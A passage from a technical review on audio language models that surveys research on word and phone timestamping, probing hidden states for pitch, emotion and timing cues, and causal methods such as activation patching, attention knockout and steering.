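Having one vector per frame doesn't guarantee good timing. Zeyer and colleagues also tested a streaming speech recogniser, an encoder trained with CTC to transcribe speech as it arrives. On TIMIT, the word times from its own output were off by 357 milliseconds on average, and only 1.1% of boundaries fell within 50 milliseconds. Using gradients reduced the average error to 127 milliseconds.

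Most of the error was a consistent delay. On Buckeye, the estimated word starts were 415 milliseconds late and the ends were 310 milliseconds late. CTC allows a model to process more sound before it outputs a label. The delay built up inside the encoder: when Zeyer and colleagues took gradients at successive layers, the estimated word times shifted from 80 milliseconds early at the input to 274 milliseconds late at the output. A phone probe on the top layer, with labels assigned by clock time, would look for each phone several phones too early.

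CTC encoders that see the whole recording have a smaller problem. They tend to output each character in one or two frames and blanks everywhere else. Zolkepli measured this in MMS-300M, an encoder built for alignment. In a typical TIMIT word, 67% of the frames were blank. The first character came 33 milliseconds after the true start, and the last one ended 26 milliseconds before the true end, so words looked shorter than they were.

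Four ways of converting the same MMS-300M outputs into word times gave errors from 29 to 47 milliseconds. Some of the timing error that seems to come from a model therefore comes from the conversion software. Because these errors are in the outputs, they don't show that the encoder's middle layers have lost information about when each phone occurred.

### Training a model to point at a frame

Most LALMs are poor at writing timestamps, but they can learn. An and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-Omni, training one version to write the time as text and others to mark it directly on the audio positions, which they call frame-level reuse. In frame-level reuse, the question comes before the audio, and a small prediction head turns the last-layer state $d_k$ at each audio position into a number.

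They tried two training objectives. The binary one treats each position as a separate yes-or-no question, with $y_k = 1$ where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere:

$$\ell_k = -\big[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

A 30-second recording has 750 positions, and only one of them is the right answer to a question about one word. Answering "no" at every position would be correct for 749 of them, so An and colleagues give the rare positive positions extra weight.

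The other objective comes from the Poisson process, a standard model of events scattered through time. The head gives each position a positive rate $\lambda_k$, with $\log \lambda_k = h^\top d_k$, where $h$ is the head's only set of weights. For $n$ events at positions $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \lambda_{t_j} + n \log \sum_{k} \lambda_k$$

With one event, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct position's share of the total rate. If the rates over five positions are 1, 1, 16, 1 and 1 and the third is correct, its share is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. If the third rate were 4 instead of 16, the share would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Raising one position's rate lowers the others' shares, so the objective needs no extra weight for rare events.

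On LibriSpeech recordings like those in training, the choice made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter model placed 97.1% of words within 40 milliseconds when it wrote the time as text, 96.5% with the binary objective and 98.1% with the Poisson objective. The gap appeared when An and colleagues tested times outside the training range:

| Times in training | Times in test | Text | Binary | Poisson |
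|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 s | 0–16 s | 97.9% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| 0–16 s | 16–20 s | 0.0% | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| 0–20 s | over 20 s | 28.6% | 87.3% | 95.2% |

In the 16-to-20-second test, a model that writes times as text has to produce numbers it never saw as correct answers during training. Its answers were off by 2.4 seconds on average, roughly the error expected if it kept writing times just under 16 seconds. The prediction heads only have to recognise the right position, wherever it falls. They are also faster, because they process the audio in one pass instead of writing out each time digit by digit. With small batches, the speed-up was more than fiftyfold.

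The Montreal Forced Aligner supplied the reference times for both training and these tests. A score of 98.1% therefore measures agreement with the aligner, which itself makes errors.

### What the states held before training

These results show what timing information the states of Qwen2.5-Omni can carry after fine-tuning. They don't prove that the states already contained the word times and the model just couldn't output them, because fine-tuning also changed the layers that compute those states.

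Training on timestamps changes how a model processes sound. *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) reports that, after such training, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni attended more to the audio in many layers while generating timestamps. Attention patterns in a fine-tuned model are therefore a poor guide to those in the original model.

An and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by freezing the model and training only the head, with the binary objective. On LibriSpeech, the head placed just 11% of words within 40 milliseconds in the 3-billion-parameter model and 6% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the accuracy after fine-tuning must therefore have come from changes to the model, at least as measured by a linear head on the last layer.

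That condition matters because word starts in Gemma 4 12B were most readable at layer 11 of 48, far below the last layer. The task also requires more than detecting a word boundary, since the state has to show that the word is the one named in the question. The frozen head still did better than the models' written answers, which were within 40 milliseconds only 0.2% and 1.1% of the time. So some timing information was present, but nobody has reported how much a similar head would recover from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni.

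### Filling in timestamp slots

A model that already has the transcript can time words without a question and answer. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder and a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The system puts two placeholders after each word of the transcript to mark its start and end. At each placeholder, the model picks one of 3,750 time steps of 80 milliseconds, which together cover 300 seconds of audio.

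Training counts errors only at the placeholders, and the model fills them all in at once. It doesn't use one predicted time as input for the next, so a wrong timestamp can't affect later ones. During training, Mu and colleagues randomly leave out some placeholders, which lets users request times for only the words they need.

Marking word times by hand is expensive, so Mu and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner to label 56,000 hours of speech in ten languages. The model's average error was 42.9 milliseconds against the aligner's labels and 32.4 against human labels, which they had only for Chinese. Halving the time step to 40 milliseconds reduced the error against the aligner's labels from 41.7 to 34.0 milliseconds, but raised the error against human labels from 27.8 to 32.5. They conclude that the finer steps made the model reproduce the aligner's tendencies.

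*Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the released version, which covers 11 languages. When Zolkepli tested this version on TIMIT, its error was 30.1 milliseconds, compared with 19.1 for its teacher, the Montreal Forced Aligner. Chu and colleagues found nearly the same gap. The released version is therefore less precise than its teacher on short, clean English recordings, but it handles long recordings well and covers all its languages with one model.

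Human labels can improve a model further. Zolkepli fine-tuned a version of Whisper to fill in similar slots, using 47 hours of speech in which people had placed or corrected every word boundary. Its error on TIMIT was 10.5 milliseconds, nearly half that of the Montreal Forced Aligner. The training data included other TIMIT speakers, so the model could also learn that corpus's conventions, such as counting the silence before a "d" as part of the word. This error is smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators, and some of the improvement may come from matching one team's habits.

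Both systems find word times, but like frame-level reuse, they don't show what the original models represented, because Mu and colleagues trained the encoder and the language model together and Zolkepli adapted both Whisper's encoder and its decoder.

### From words to phones

Accurate word times narrow the search for a phone but don't show exactly where it starts and ends. The invented "tell" from earlier lasts 240 milliseconds, with 55 for the t, 80 for the vowel and 105 for the l. Someone who knew only the word's start and end might divide it into three equal parts, which would put both inner boundaries 25 milliseconds late. With an error like Voxtral's 53 milliseconds at the start of the word, the estimate could miss the t almost entirely.

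A pronouncing dictionary can supply the expected phones, and the Montreal Forced Aligner then times them well. On TIMIT, its phone boundaries were off by 11.6 milliseconds on average when the phones on both sides were correct. But the dictionary often supplies the wrong phones. Chu and colleagues report that speakers in Buckeye pronounce 58.7% of the words differently from the standard.

Even when given the correct words and clean audio, the aligners that worked out their own phones had phone error rates of 26% to 36%. Some of these errors come from differences in labelling, such as TIMIT's separate label for the closure before a "b". The recognisers in *FA-Bench* that produce words and times in one step don't give phone times.

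For someone studying the dark l in an American "tell", word times are best used to find the right stretch of audio positions. A CTC phone probe can then work within that stretch without exact phone times. When exact times matter, a person or a phone recogniser has to identify the sounds first, and then an aligner that accepts phones can time them. Given TIMIT's hand-marked phones, one such aligner, FALCON, had an average boundary error of 22 milliseconds.

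Gradients could in principle be used to estimate when each phone occurs in a recording given to an LALM. The formula works for any symbol the model can output, and Shi and colleagues have already trained Qwen2.5-Omni to output phones. For example, the gradient for the symbol "l" would show which moments of the recording most affect the model's prediction of that symbol. Zeyer and colleagues measured only word boundaries, so the accuracy of phone times is unknown.

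## Why do models fail questions whose answers a probe can read?

When An and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-Omni and trained only a small prediction head on it, the head located words poorly, but still better than the model's written answers did. The gap is much larger for other properties of speech, where a probe can be right almost every time on recordings for which the model does no better than chance. A model's text output is therefore a poor guide to what its internal states contain. Probe scores also need careful interpretation, because the probe often has an easier task than the model.

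### The same recordings, probed and asked

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. A transcript is usually enough for 36 of the tasks. Another 30 concern the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's age or emotion, and 12 concern patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed. The other 14 are mixed.

A model's gain from the sound beyond the words is its accuracy on the original recordings minus its accuracy when a synthetic voice reads the transcripts. On questions about patterns within a recording, the open models scored on average only 3.1 percentage points higher with the originals, while Gemini scored 26.4 points higher. The open models answered 33.5% of these questions correctly and Gemini 75.4%.

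Peng, Nuchged and Yao trained linear probes on the audio positions of Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B at every layer to find out whether these open models lacked the information or failed to use it. To test pitch, they joined two sentences by the same speaker, with half a second of silence between them, and raised the pitch of one and lowered the pitch of the other. To test length, they stretched one word, typically to 2.4 times its duration. The models also answered questions about the same recordings.

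| Question | Model | Probe | Model's answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which part is higher in pitch? | Gemma 4 12B | 97.9% (layer 4) | 49.4% | 50% |
| Which part is higher in pitch? | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 88.0% (layer 2) | 54.3% | 50% |
| Which word is prolonged? | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 96.2% (last layer) | 37.1% | 25% |

In both models, the best probe did better than the model's written answers on every probed task. Pitch becomes harder to read in later layers, which could explain the wrong answers about pitch. A similar decline doesn't explain the wrong answers about the prolonged word, because a probe could still identify that word in the top layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. The layer below must also have held this information, and answer positions can attend to that layer.

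### What the probe gets for free

Peng, Nuchged and Yao tell the probe where each part of the recording starts and ends. For pitch, the probe averages the states within each part and works from the difference:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot (\bar h_{1} - \bar h_{2}) + b$$

If some direction $w$ in the states tracks pitch, the sign of the score gives the answer. The states only have to record the pitch at each moment, because the averaging and the comparison happen outside the model. To answer the question itself, the model has to find where the first part ends, compare the two parts and choose a letter. The probe's result of 97.9% therefore shows that Gemma's layer 4 records pitch well, which Rahul and colleagues had also found. It doesn't show that any layer has computed which part is higher.

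Peng, Nuchged and Yao acknowledge that the probes' labels and boundaries account for some of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models leave available information unused.

### Training the layers where the cues fade

Several cues become harder to read between layers 10 and 25 of Gemma and between layers 2 and 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni. Peng, Nuchged and Yao trained LoRA adapters in only those layers, using about 104,000 questions on 219 hours of audio. They also included 16,000 questions about spoken content and penalised the model for departing from its original output probabilities on them. Without this penalty, Gemma's accuracy on the transcript tasks fell by 10.5 points.

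| Tasks | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from a transcript | 78.3% → 79.1% | 83.4% → 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Recording as a whole | 34.7% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Patterns within a recording | 35.4% → 66.2% | 34.0% → 78.4% | 75.4% |

In Gemma, training layers 10 to 25 raised accuracy on patterns within a recording by 30.8 points, while training layers 32 to 47 raised it by 11.4. Training all 48 layers raised it by 34.9 points, only 4.1 more than training layers 10 to 25 alone.

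The trained additions can be switched on at only some positions. In Gemma, switching them on only at audio positions kept 76% of the gain for whole-recording tasks and 57% for patterns within a recording. Switching them on only at text positions kept 22% and 33%. Gemma therefore improved mostly by processing the sound differently, and less by learning how to read the question or write the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and text positions each accounted for about a third of the gain for patterns within a recording, and the rest required both.

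On the 11 tasks with probes, answer accuracy rose by about 27 points in each model, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. For counting speakers, probe accuracy changed by less than 5 points, while answer accuracy rose by more than 30. This fits the idea that the models learned to use information they already had. But they may also have learned to make the comparisons that the researchers had made for the probe, which would be a new skill.

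The training questions followed the formats of 34 of the benchmark tasks, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with those formats. A version of Gemma trained without questions on gender or word stress still improved on both. On seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, which had no matching training questions, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 4.3 points and Gemma lost 4.1.

### Equal scores, unequal states

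*VocalGrad* contains the clearest case of models' internal states differing in ways their answers don't show. Ryu and Yanaka took spoken sentences, gradually changed one property, such as volume or pitch, and asked whether it increased or decreased. People answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.8% for Kimi-Audio, the best of five models.

Kimi-Audio scored 50.5% on both volume and pitch, but probing and fine-tuning showed that the two failures were different. Probes could read changes in volume almost perfectly from the last layer, while changes in pitch became harder to read in higher layers. When Ryu and Yanaka fine-tuned only Kimi-Audio's output layer, accuracy rose to 88.2% for volume but only to 57.0% for pitch. Fine-tuning every linear layer brought both to nearly 100%.

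Many of the answers hardly depended on the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" 0.7% of the time, and Step-Audio 2 mini 87%. Rewording the pitch question changed the share of Kimi-Audio's answers that meant "increase" from 0.1% to 40.1%, but accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 51.5%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt didn't help either.

Ryu and Yanaka also probed the single position where the answer begins. From about layer 5, a probe there could read the direction of change without anyone marking out parts of the recording. This weakens the objection that the researchers do the comparing for the probe.

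However, the probe may be using a shortcut. A clip with rising volume starts unusually quiet, and one with falling volume starts unusually loud, so the volume near the start can reveal the direction. A probe on Kimi-Audio's first language-model layer scored 85.5% using one position a quarter of the way through the audio. The encoder may have passed some later sound to that position, but a state that encodes how loud the clip is at the start would also explain much of this score. The probe would then be right even though the model had not detected any change in volume.

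### Speaking style

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Heard but Not Heeded* that the model that best preserved information about speaking style through its layers was also the worst at answering questions about it, so losing that information can't be the main reason for wrong answers. They used recordings of four people reading the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispered and laughing. They averaged each layer's states over the whole recording and trained linear probes on three speakers at a time, testing on the fourth. They also asked each model to describe the tone and matched its words to the styles. Chance accuracy was 14.3%.

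| Model | Probe accuracy from first to last decoder layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | steady at 78–80% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | falls from 81% to 74% | 53.7% |
| Chroma | 58%, rises to 80%, falls to 60% | 22.6% |

Qwen2-Audio mostly classified tone from the words. Chroma often did too. It labeled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles of delivery, including the laughing one. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the delivery.

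Some of the gap comes from scoring. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad reading as "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it fits slow, quiet speech. Vocabulary can't explain Qwen2-Audio's result, though, because the prompt offered "whispering" as an example and the model still identified only 1.2% of the whispered recordings, compared with 93.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

Koduru and colleagues attribute this difference to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to generate speech. That is plausible, but Chroma also generates speech and still relied mainly on the words.

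In Chroma, probe accuracy for style dips to 58% and then recovers to 80% in later layers, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean the information was lost. Either the information was present throughout in a form or place the probe missed, or it reached the later layers by another route. A small nonlinear probe did no better at the dip, so a slightly more flexible classifier wouldn't have found it.

### Bad decisions and unread evidence

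A model can have the right evidence in its scores for the possible answers and still choose badly. It can also have evidence in its state that never affects those scores. Two of the *Beyond the Transcript* researchers, Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured the two problems separately. They asked five LALMs whether speakers in two collections of acted speech sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, with a letter for each option. At the point where the model writes the letter, they compared four accuracies:

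- $A_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of the model's actual answer.
- $A_{\text{opt}}$ is the accuracy of picking the letter with the highest score.
- $A_{\text{aff}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the differences between the four letters' scores.
- $A_{\text{state}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the whole hidden state.

The total gap is then the sum of three steps:

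$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}) + (A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}) + (A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}})$$

The first step was practically zero, so the models did write the letter they scored highest. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, accuracy was 47.4% for the models' answers, 57.1% for the classifier on the scores, and 75.2% for the classifier on the state. About a third of the gap therefore came from poor use of the scores, and the rest appeared only when a classifier could read the whole state.

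Models differed widely in how much of their error came from poor use of their own scores. On the CREMA-D collection, Qwen2-Audio answered 70.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.0% for a linear rule applied to its scores and 95.9% for a probe, so better use of its scores would fix most of its errors. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the corresponding figures were 27.9%, 35.4% and 72.2%, so no linear rule applied to its scores would help much.

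One cause of bad decisions is a standing preference for some letters. Suppose a model gives "happy" an average probability of 0.55 and each other emotion 0.15, although all four are equally common. Peng and Nuchged correct this by adding an offset to each option's score, where $\hat p_k$ is the average probability of option $k$:

$$b_k = -\log \hat p_k + \tfrac14 \sum_j \log \hat p_j$$

Here the offset is −0.97 for "happy" and +0.32 for the others. If the model rated a recording 0.45 happy and 0.35 sad, the correction would change its answer to sad. The correction uses no emotion labels, but it needs a batch of recordings in which the emotions are about equally common. It improved the answers in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points.

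The larger step, from the scores to the whole state, is harder to interpret because the classifier on the state might benefit simply from having more inputs. Four scores have only three independent differences, while a state has thousands of numbers. Peng and Nuchged therefore also compared sets of three directions at an intermediate layer. In Phi-4-Multimodal on CREMA-D, the three directions that separate the answer letters gave 34.2% on new speakers, about 2 points better than three random directions. Three directions chosen using labels, from outside those that set the letters' scores, gave 66.8%. So the extra evidence is real, and reading it does not require thousands of inputs. Testing whether the model uses it requires altering the states.

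### Why some probes find no loss

Pitch, accent and several other cues fade with depth, as do phones in Gemma 4 12B. *Where Does the Sound Go?*, by Jo, Lee and colleagues, seems to contradict this. In their models, which pair different encoders with the same language model, information about the sound stayed readable up to the last layer, but the answers were still poor. A probe on Whisper-small's encoder identified a musical instrument's family 97% of the time, while the full model with that encoder answered correctly only 14% of the time.

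Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the properties each study tested. In VocalGrad, the same probes on the same models found that volume stayed readable up to the top layer while pitch faded. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the prolonged word stayed readable, but the stressed word became less so. Jo and colleagues mostly tested what kind of sound a recording contains, such as a siren, a flute or a cough. Their models had learned to caption sounds, which rewards keeping that kind of information, so those results give little reason to expect phones to last equally well.

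The model matters too, since the performance of identical probes on speaking style held steady in Qwen2-Audio but declined in Qwen2.5-Omni. The type of probe seems to matter less. Koduru and colleagues tried a small nonlinear network at 19 layers across four models, and it never beat the linear probe by more than 0.4 points.

A probe's results can depend heavily on how researchers train and test it. Rahul and colleagues could read the speaker's sex from Gemma 4 12B with little loss up to layer 33. When Peng, Nuchged and Yao probed for the same property in *Beyond the Transcript*, accuracy fell between layers 10 and 25 and ended at 56.6%, not far above chance. Rahul and colleagues used the base model and trained and tested within TIMIT. Peng, Nuchged and Yao used the instruction-tuned version and only 880 recordings, and they trained on one collection and tested on another. The later layers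 may still separate men from women within one set of recordings, but in a way that doesn't carry over to another.

### What averaging over time can hide

Some researchers probe single frames, and others average the states over a word, a segment or a whole recording. The two approaches can give different curves for the same states.

Averaging across frames helps when a property stays the same throughout a recording. In a hypothetical example, the average states for two speaking styles differ along one direction, and each frame adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise is independent across frames, averaging 49 frames reduces its standard deviation to about 0.29.

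| Layer | Distance between styles | Accuracy, one frame | Accuracy, average of 49 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Late | 1 | 60% | 96% |

A researcher who probed single frames would report a steep decline, while one who probed averages across frames would report that the model kept the information. The difference would be smaller in practice, because noise in neighbouring frames is not independent.

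Averaging a model's states over time can erase how a property changes. Loudness values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 have the same average, so a probe on that average couldn't tell a rise from a fall even if every state encoded loudness perfectly. To keep the order, Ryu and Yanaka averaged within 16 successive segments and joined the results. Even these segments are too long for phones, because in a four-second clip each would cover a quarter of a second, which is enough time for several phones.

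In encoders, the method used to combine a word's frames into one vector affects what information survives. Choi and colleagues (2024) compared methods on HuBERT and found that taking the middle frame preserved more of the word's identity, while averaging preserved more of its meaning. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) says that averaging over a word may erase the changes within it, and also reports experiments that average over single phonemes instead. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by probing individual frames.

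In an LALM, a probe's score also depends on which positions are averaged. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports testing probes on 235 questions that the recordings gave too little evidence to answer. The probes had to tell two groups of these questions apart. Their score is the chance of ranking a random question from one group above a random one from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. At the last position of the prompt, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.77 in the upper half of the model. When they used an average over the audio positions, they scored between 0.32 and 0.57. If the question came after the audio, the audio positions had no access to it.

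Averaging could therefore account for part of the conflict over whether information fades, but nobody has tested this directly. None of these studies compared frame-level and averaged probes on the same layers of an LALM, and Jo and colleagues don't specify how they combined positions for their layer-by-layer probes. The results for the speaker's sex in Gemma suggest that averaging isn't the whole explanation, because the single-frame probes showed less decline.

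### Can the model use what a probe finds?

A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples is a new classifier, so its success may show little about the model. Jo and colleagues tried to address this problem by using the model's own output layer. They froze everything except the rows that score the answer letters, then trained those rows on labelled examples. The table gives accuracy with Whisper-small's encoder.

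| Task | Original answers | Letter preferences corrected | Letter rows trained | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digit | 74.5% | 79.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Emotion | 57.9% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| Musical instrument | 14.7% | 16.7% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Music genre | 13.7% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 79.6% |

They conclude that the wrong answers come more from the output layer than from the states. The experiment shows that the evidence had reached the position where the answer begins, but it is a weaker reply to the sceptic than it seems. Each letter's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so training the letter rows with labels amounts to training a linear probe, and the last two columns should nearly match. If "A" always stands for the same instrument, as the design suggests, the new row for "A" has learned to detect that instrument and would not work for a question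 with different options. The same objection applies, less strictly, to fine-tuning only the output layer in VocalGrad.

Changing the answer format is more informative because it involves no training. When Jo and colleagues replaced the letters with the words for the options, accuracy on spoken digits rose from 74.5% to 99.0%. The model had recognised the digits and had trouble only with the letters. For musical instruments, accuracy with words was 12.1%, slightly lower than with letters, so the model had probably never learned to connect those sounds with their names. Its audio training covered transcription, sound captions and emotion.

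The sceptic's objection does not apply to Peng and Nuchged's label-free correction either. The correction teaches the model nothing about how emotions sound, so any improvement must come from evidence already in the model's scores. The largest improvement was 13.9 points. The rest of the gap in their study depends on classifiers that learned from labels, and could be information that the model cannot use.

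A model can also outperform a probe, so the probe's score isn't an upper limit on the model's accuracy. In one of Jo and colleagues' tests with Whisper-tiny's encoder, the model named the speaker's emotion correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a linear probe on its last layer. The model had been trained on emotion recognition, partly with recordings from the same collection, and may have combined the words with the voice in a way that the probe couldn't learn from its examples.

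The missing experiment for phones would both probe a model and question it. Rahul and colleagues probed phones in Gemma 4 12B without asking the model about them, and Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni about pronunciation without probing its states. A researcher could ask Gemma which of two sounds a speaker used in a word, correct for its preference for certain answer letters without using labels, and compare the result with a phone probe on the same recordings.

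## Which internal signals change the answer when they are altered?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects in a hidden state by changing that state while the model is running. They can replace the state with one from another run (activation patching), remove part of it, or push it in a chosen direction (steering). The rest of the model then runs as usual, so any difference in the answer comes from the change.

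### One swap, step by step

In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) built pairs of recordings that contain the same two sounds in opposite orders, and used them to test three LALMs: Audio Flamingo Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. For example, a dog might bark before a siren sounds in one ten-second recording and after it in the other. Both recordings come with the same question, "Does the dog bark occur before or after the siren?"

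They supplied the first words of the answer, such as "The dog bark occurs", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "before". Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the first recording, $x$, and 0.1 for the mirrored one, $y$. They then ran $x$ again, but at layer $L$ they replaced the states at some positions with the states from $y$. If the probability falls to 0.3, the shift is

$$S_L = \frac{p_x - p_{\tilde{x}_L}}{p_x - p_y} = \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

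A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answered as if it had received the other recording.

In the early layers of all three models, swapping the audio positions strongly affected the answer, while swapping the text positions had very little effect. The effect of the audio positions weakened in the middle layers, where swapping only the words that name the sound ("dog bark") shifted the answer substantially. In later layers, the last position before the answer mattered most. Swapping the words "before or after" had almost no effect in any layer. Information about the order therefore seems to pass from the audio positions to the words that name the sound, and then to the last position before the answer.

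A probe might have found the order at all of these positions, but it would not have shown at which depth the model depends on each. Copying the top-layer state at the last position necessarily copies the answer too, because the model computes its next word directly from that state. The middle-layer result is more informative, because the words "dog bark" are identical in both runs and their states can differ only through what the model has added from the sound.

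### Recordings rarely line up

Researchers who study text models can swap one word for another and leave everything else in place. This is harder with speech because the same word can vary in length. At 40 milliseconds per position, "tell" fills six positions if one speaker takes 240 milliseconds to say it, and eight if another takes 320. Everything after the word is then shifted by two positions, and copying states between matching positions in the two recordings would put part of a vowel where an l belongs.

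Information about a single sound also spans several positions. If a researcher replaces the signal at one position, later layers can still use evidence of the original sound from neighbouring positions.

Primus and Widmer avoided the mismatch by building pairs of equal length. Others copy states only at text positions, which match whenever the question is the same. A third option is to edit the audio itself. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) replaces the audio between a word's start and end times, then measures how the probability of the correct text for that word changes. This method doesn't require matching positions, but it can't show which layer carried the information.

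### From the recording to the answer

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced the recording with silence of the same length, which keeps the number of audio positions equal. They asked five models about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about which animal made a sound. They then copied states from the run with the real recording into the run with silence and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

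$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They kept only recordings that the model got right with the sound and wrong without it.

When all the text positions at one layer were copied, recovery rose gradually with depth in the two DeSTA models and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero until the last third of the network and then jumped. In Voxtral, it peaked much earlier, at least for emotion and gender.

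Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could save computation in the Qwen models by having the early layers process only text. The experiment doesn't support this, because it copied only text states and didn't test what the early layers do at audio positions. In Gemma 4 12B, phones become readable in the early layers.

Silence is also an imprecise comparison because it removes the words, the voice and the background together, so recovery can't show which of them the model used. A more specific test for gender would compare the same sentence spoken by a man and a woman.

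When positions were copied one at a time, the last position gave the highest recovery in every model. This shows what information the last position holds, but not whether that information came from the audio or from earlier words of the question.

An attention knockout can separate these routes by blocking one group of positions from attending to another while the rest of the model runs as usual. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked three routes in four LALMs: from audio to the question, from audio to the answer, and from the question to the answer. They blocked each route in five adjacent layers at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on LibriSpeech transcription and MMAU multiple-choice questions.

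Transcription generally suffered most when the answer could not attend to the audio, while multiple-choice accuracy depended more on the two routes through the question. This makes sense because each new word of a transcript needs a different stretch of sound, but a multiple-choice answer may need only one fact, which the model has already gathered while processing the question.

A knockout also changes the routes it doesn't block. If a position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others and the researcher blocks the first, the remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4, so the position receives more from the other two. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because information from the audio can still reach the answer in every layer outside the five blocked ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the routes differ in importance between the two tasks.

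The researchers had started from a puzzle about joined recordings. Playing two clips back to back barely changed Audio Flamingo Next's word error rate, which rose from 1.7% to 1.9%. But the model answered only 43.7% of questions about two joined spoken commands correctly, although it recognised 96.7% of the commands when they were played singly. Probes on the question's words could still identify the commands up to 80.5% of the time, so much of the information had reached those words. However, the knockouts don't show where the failure occurs, because the researchers ran them on ordinary clips that the models handled well.

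### Steering, and what else it moves

Swapping shows that a state matters. Steering tests a more specific idea, that a particular direction in the state stands for a particular property.

Primus and Widmer looked for a direction that stands for time. They placed single sounds at different moments in 30-second recordings and asked whether each sound was present. They grouped the states at the sound's name into 2.5-second bins by when the sound occurred, and subtracted the average state for that kind of sound:

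$$\tau_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h - \mu_c \mid t \in B_k\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the state, $\mu_c$ the average for sound class $c$, and $B_k$ the $k$-th bin. The resulting vectors trace a curved path from early to late. In recordings of varying length, position along the path matched the sound's *relative* time more closely than its time in seconds.

They then pushed the state at the sound's name towards one end of the path, using natural household recordings. When the push opposed the model's original answer, it reversed that answer in 82% of cases for Audio Flamingo Next, 84.2% for MOSS-Audio and 70.7% for Qwen3-Omni. Pushes towards "late" favoured "after" and pushes towards "early" favoured "before", a pattern that general damage to the state would not produce. Answers that already agreed with the push stayed the same 99.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence about side effects because the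 push already favoured those answers.

The same pushes did not reliably change the start times that the models wrote. A push towards the end barely changed the answers of Audio Flamingo Next and MOSS-Audio, while a push towards the beginning often changed Audio Flamingo Next's answer to 0 seconds. Primus and Widmer conclude that the models use different mechanisms to determine order and exact time.

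The precision of the states fits that view. A small network trained to read a sound's midpoint from its name was off by 3.5 to 4 seconds. That is better than always guessing the middle of the recording, which would be off by about 7.5 seconds if the sounds are evenly spread, but too coarse for a timestamp. MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni wrote start times that were off by only 2.0 and 2.2 seconds, though on different recordings, so they probably had a better source of timing elsewhere. However, a single push at one layer may be too crude to change a written number, so the evidence for two mechanisms isn't conclusive.

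Steering can appear to correct a model's answers when it only biases them. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, subtracted the average state for neutral speech from the average for angry speech at the position where the answer begins, then added the difference to new recordings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model called angry rose from 36.6% to 100%. A model that called every clip angry would also score 100%, and under strong enough steering the model did call some neutral clips angry. Peng and Nuchged say that the method drives the model towards one answer and does not selectively restore the right one.

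Their patching test is less open to this objection. They took pairs of clips with the same speaker and matching words but different emotions, and copied the model's internal state at the answer position from one clip to the other. Because the model itself produced the copied state, it is less likely to be unlike anything the later layers have processed before. On one collection of acted speech, copying the state shifted the answer scores the expected way in all sixteen combinations of model, emotion pair and direction, and by similar amounts in both directions.

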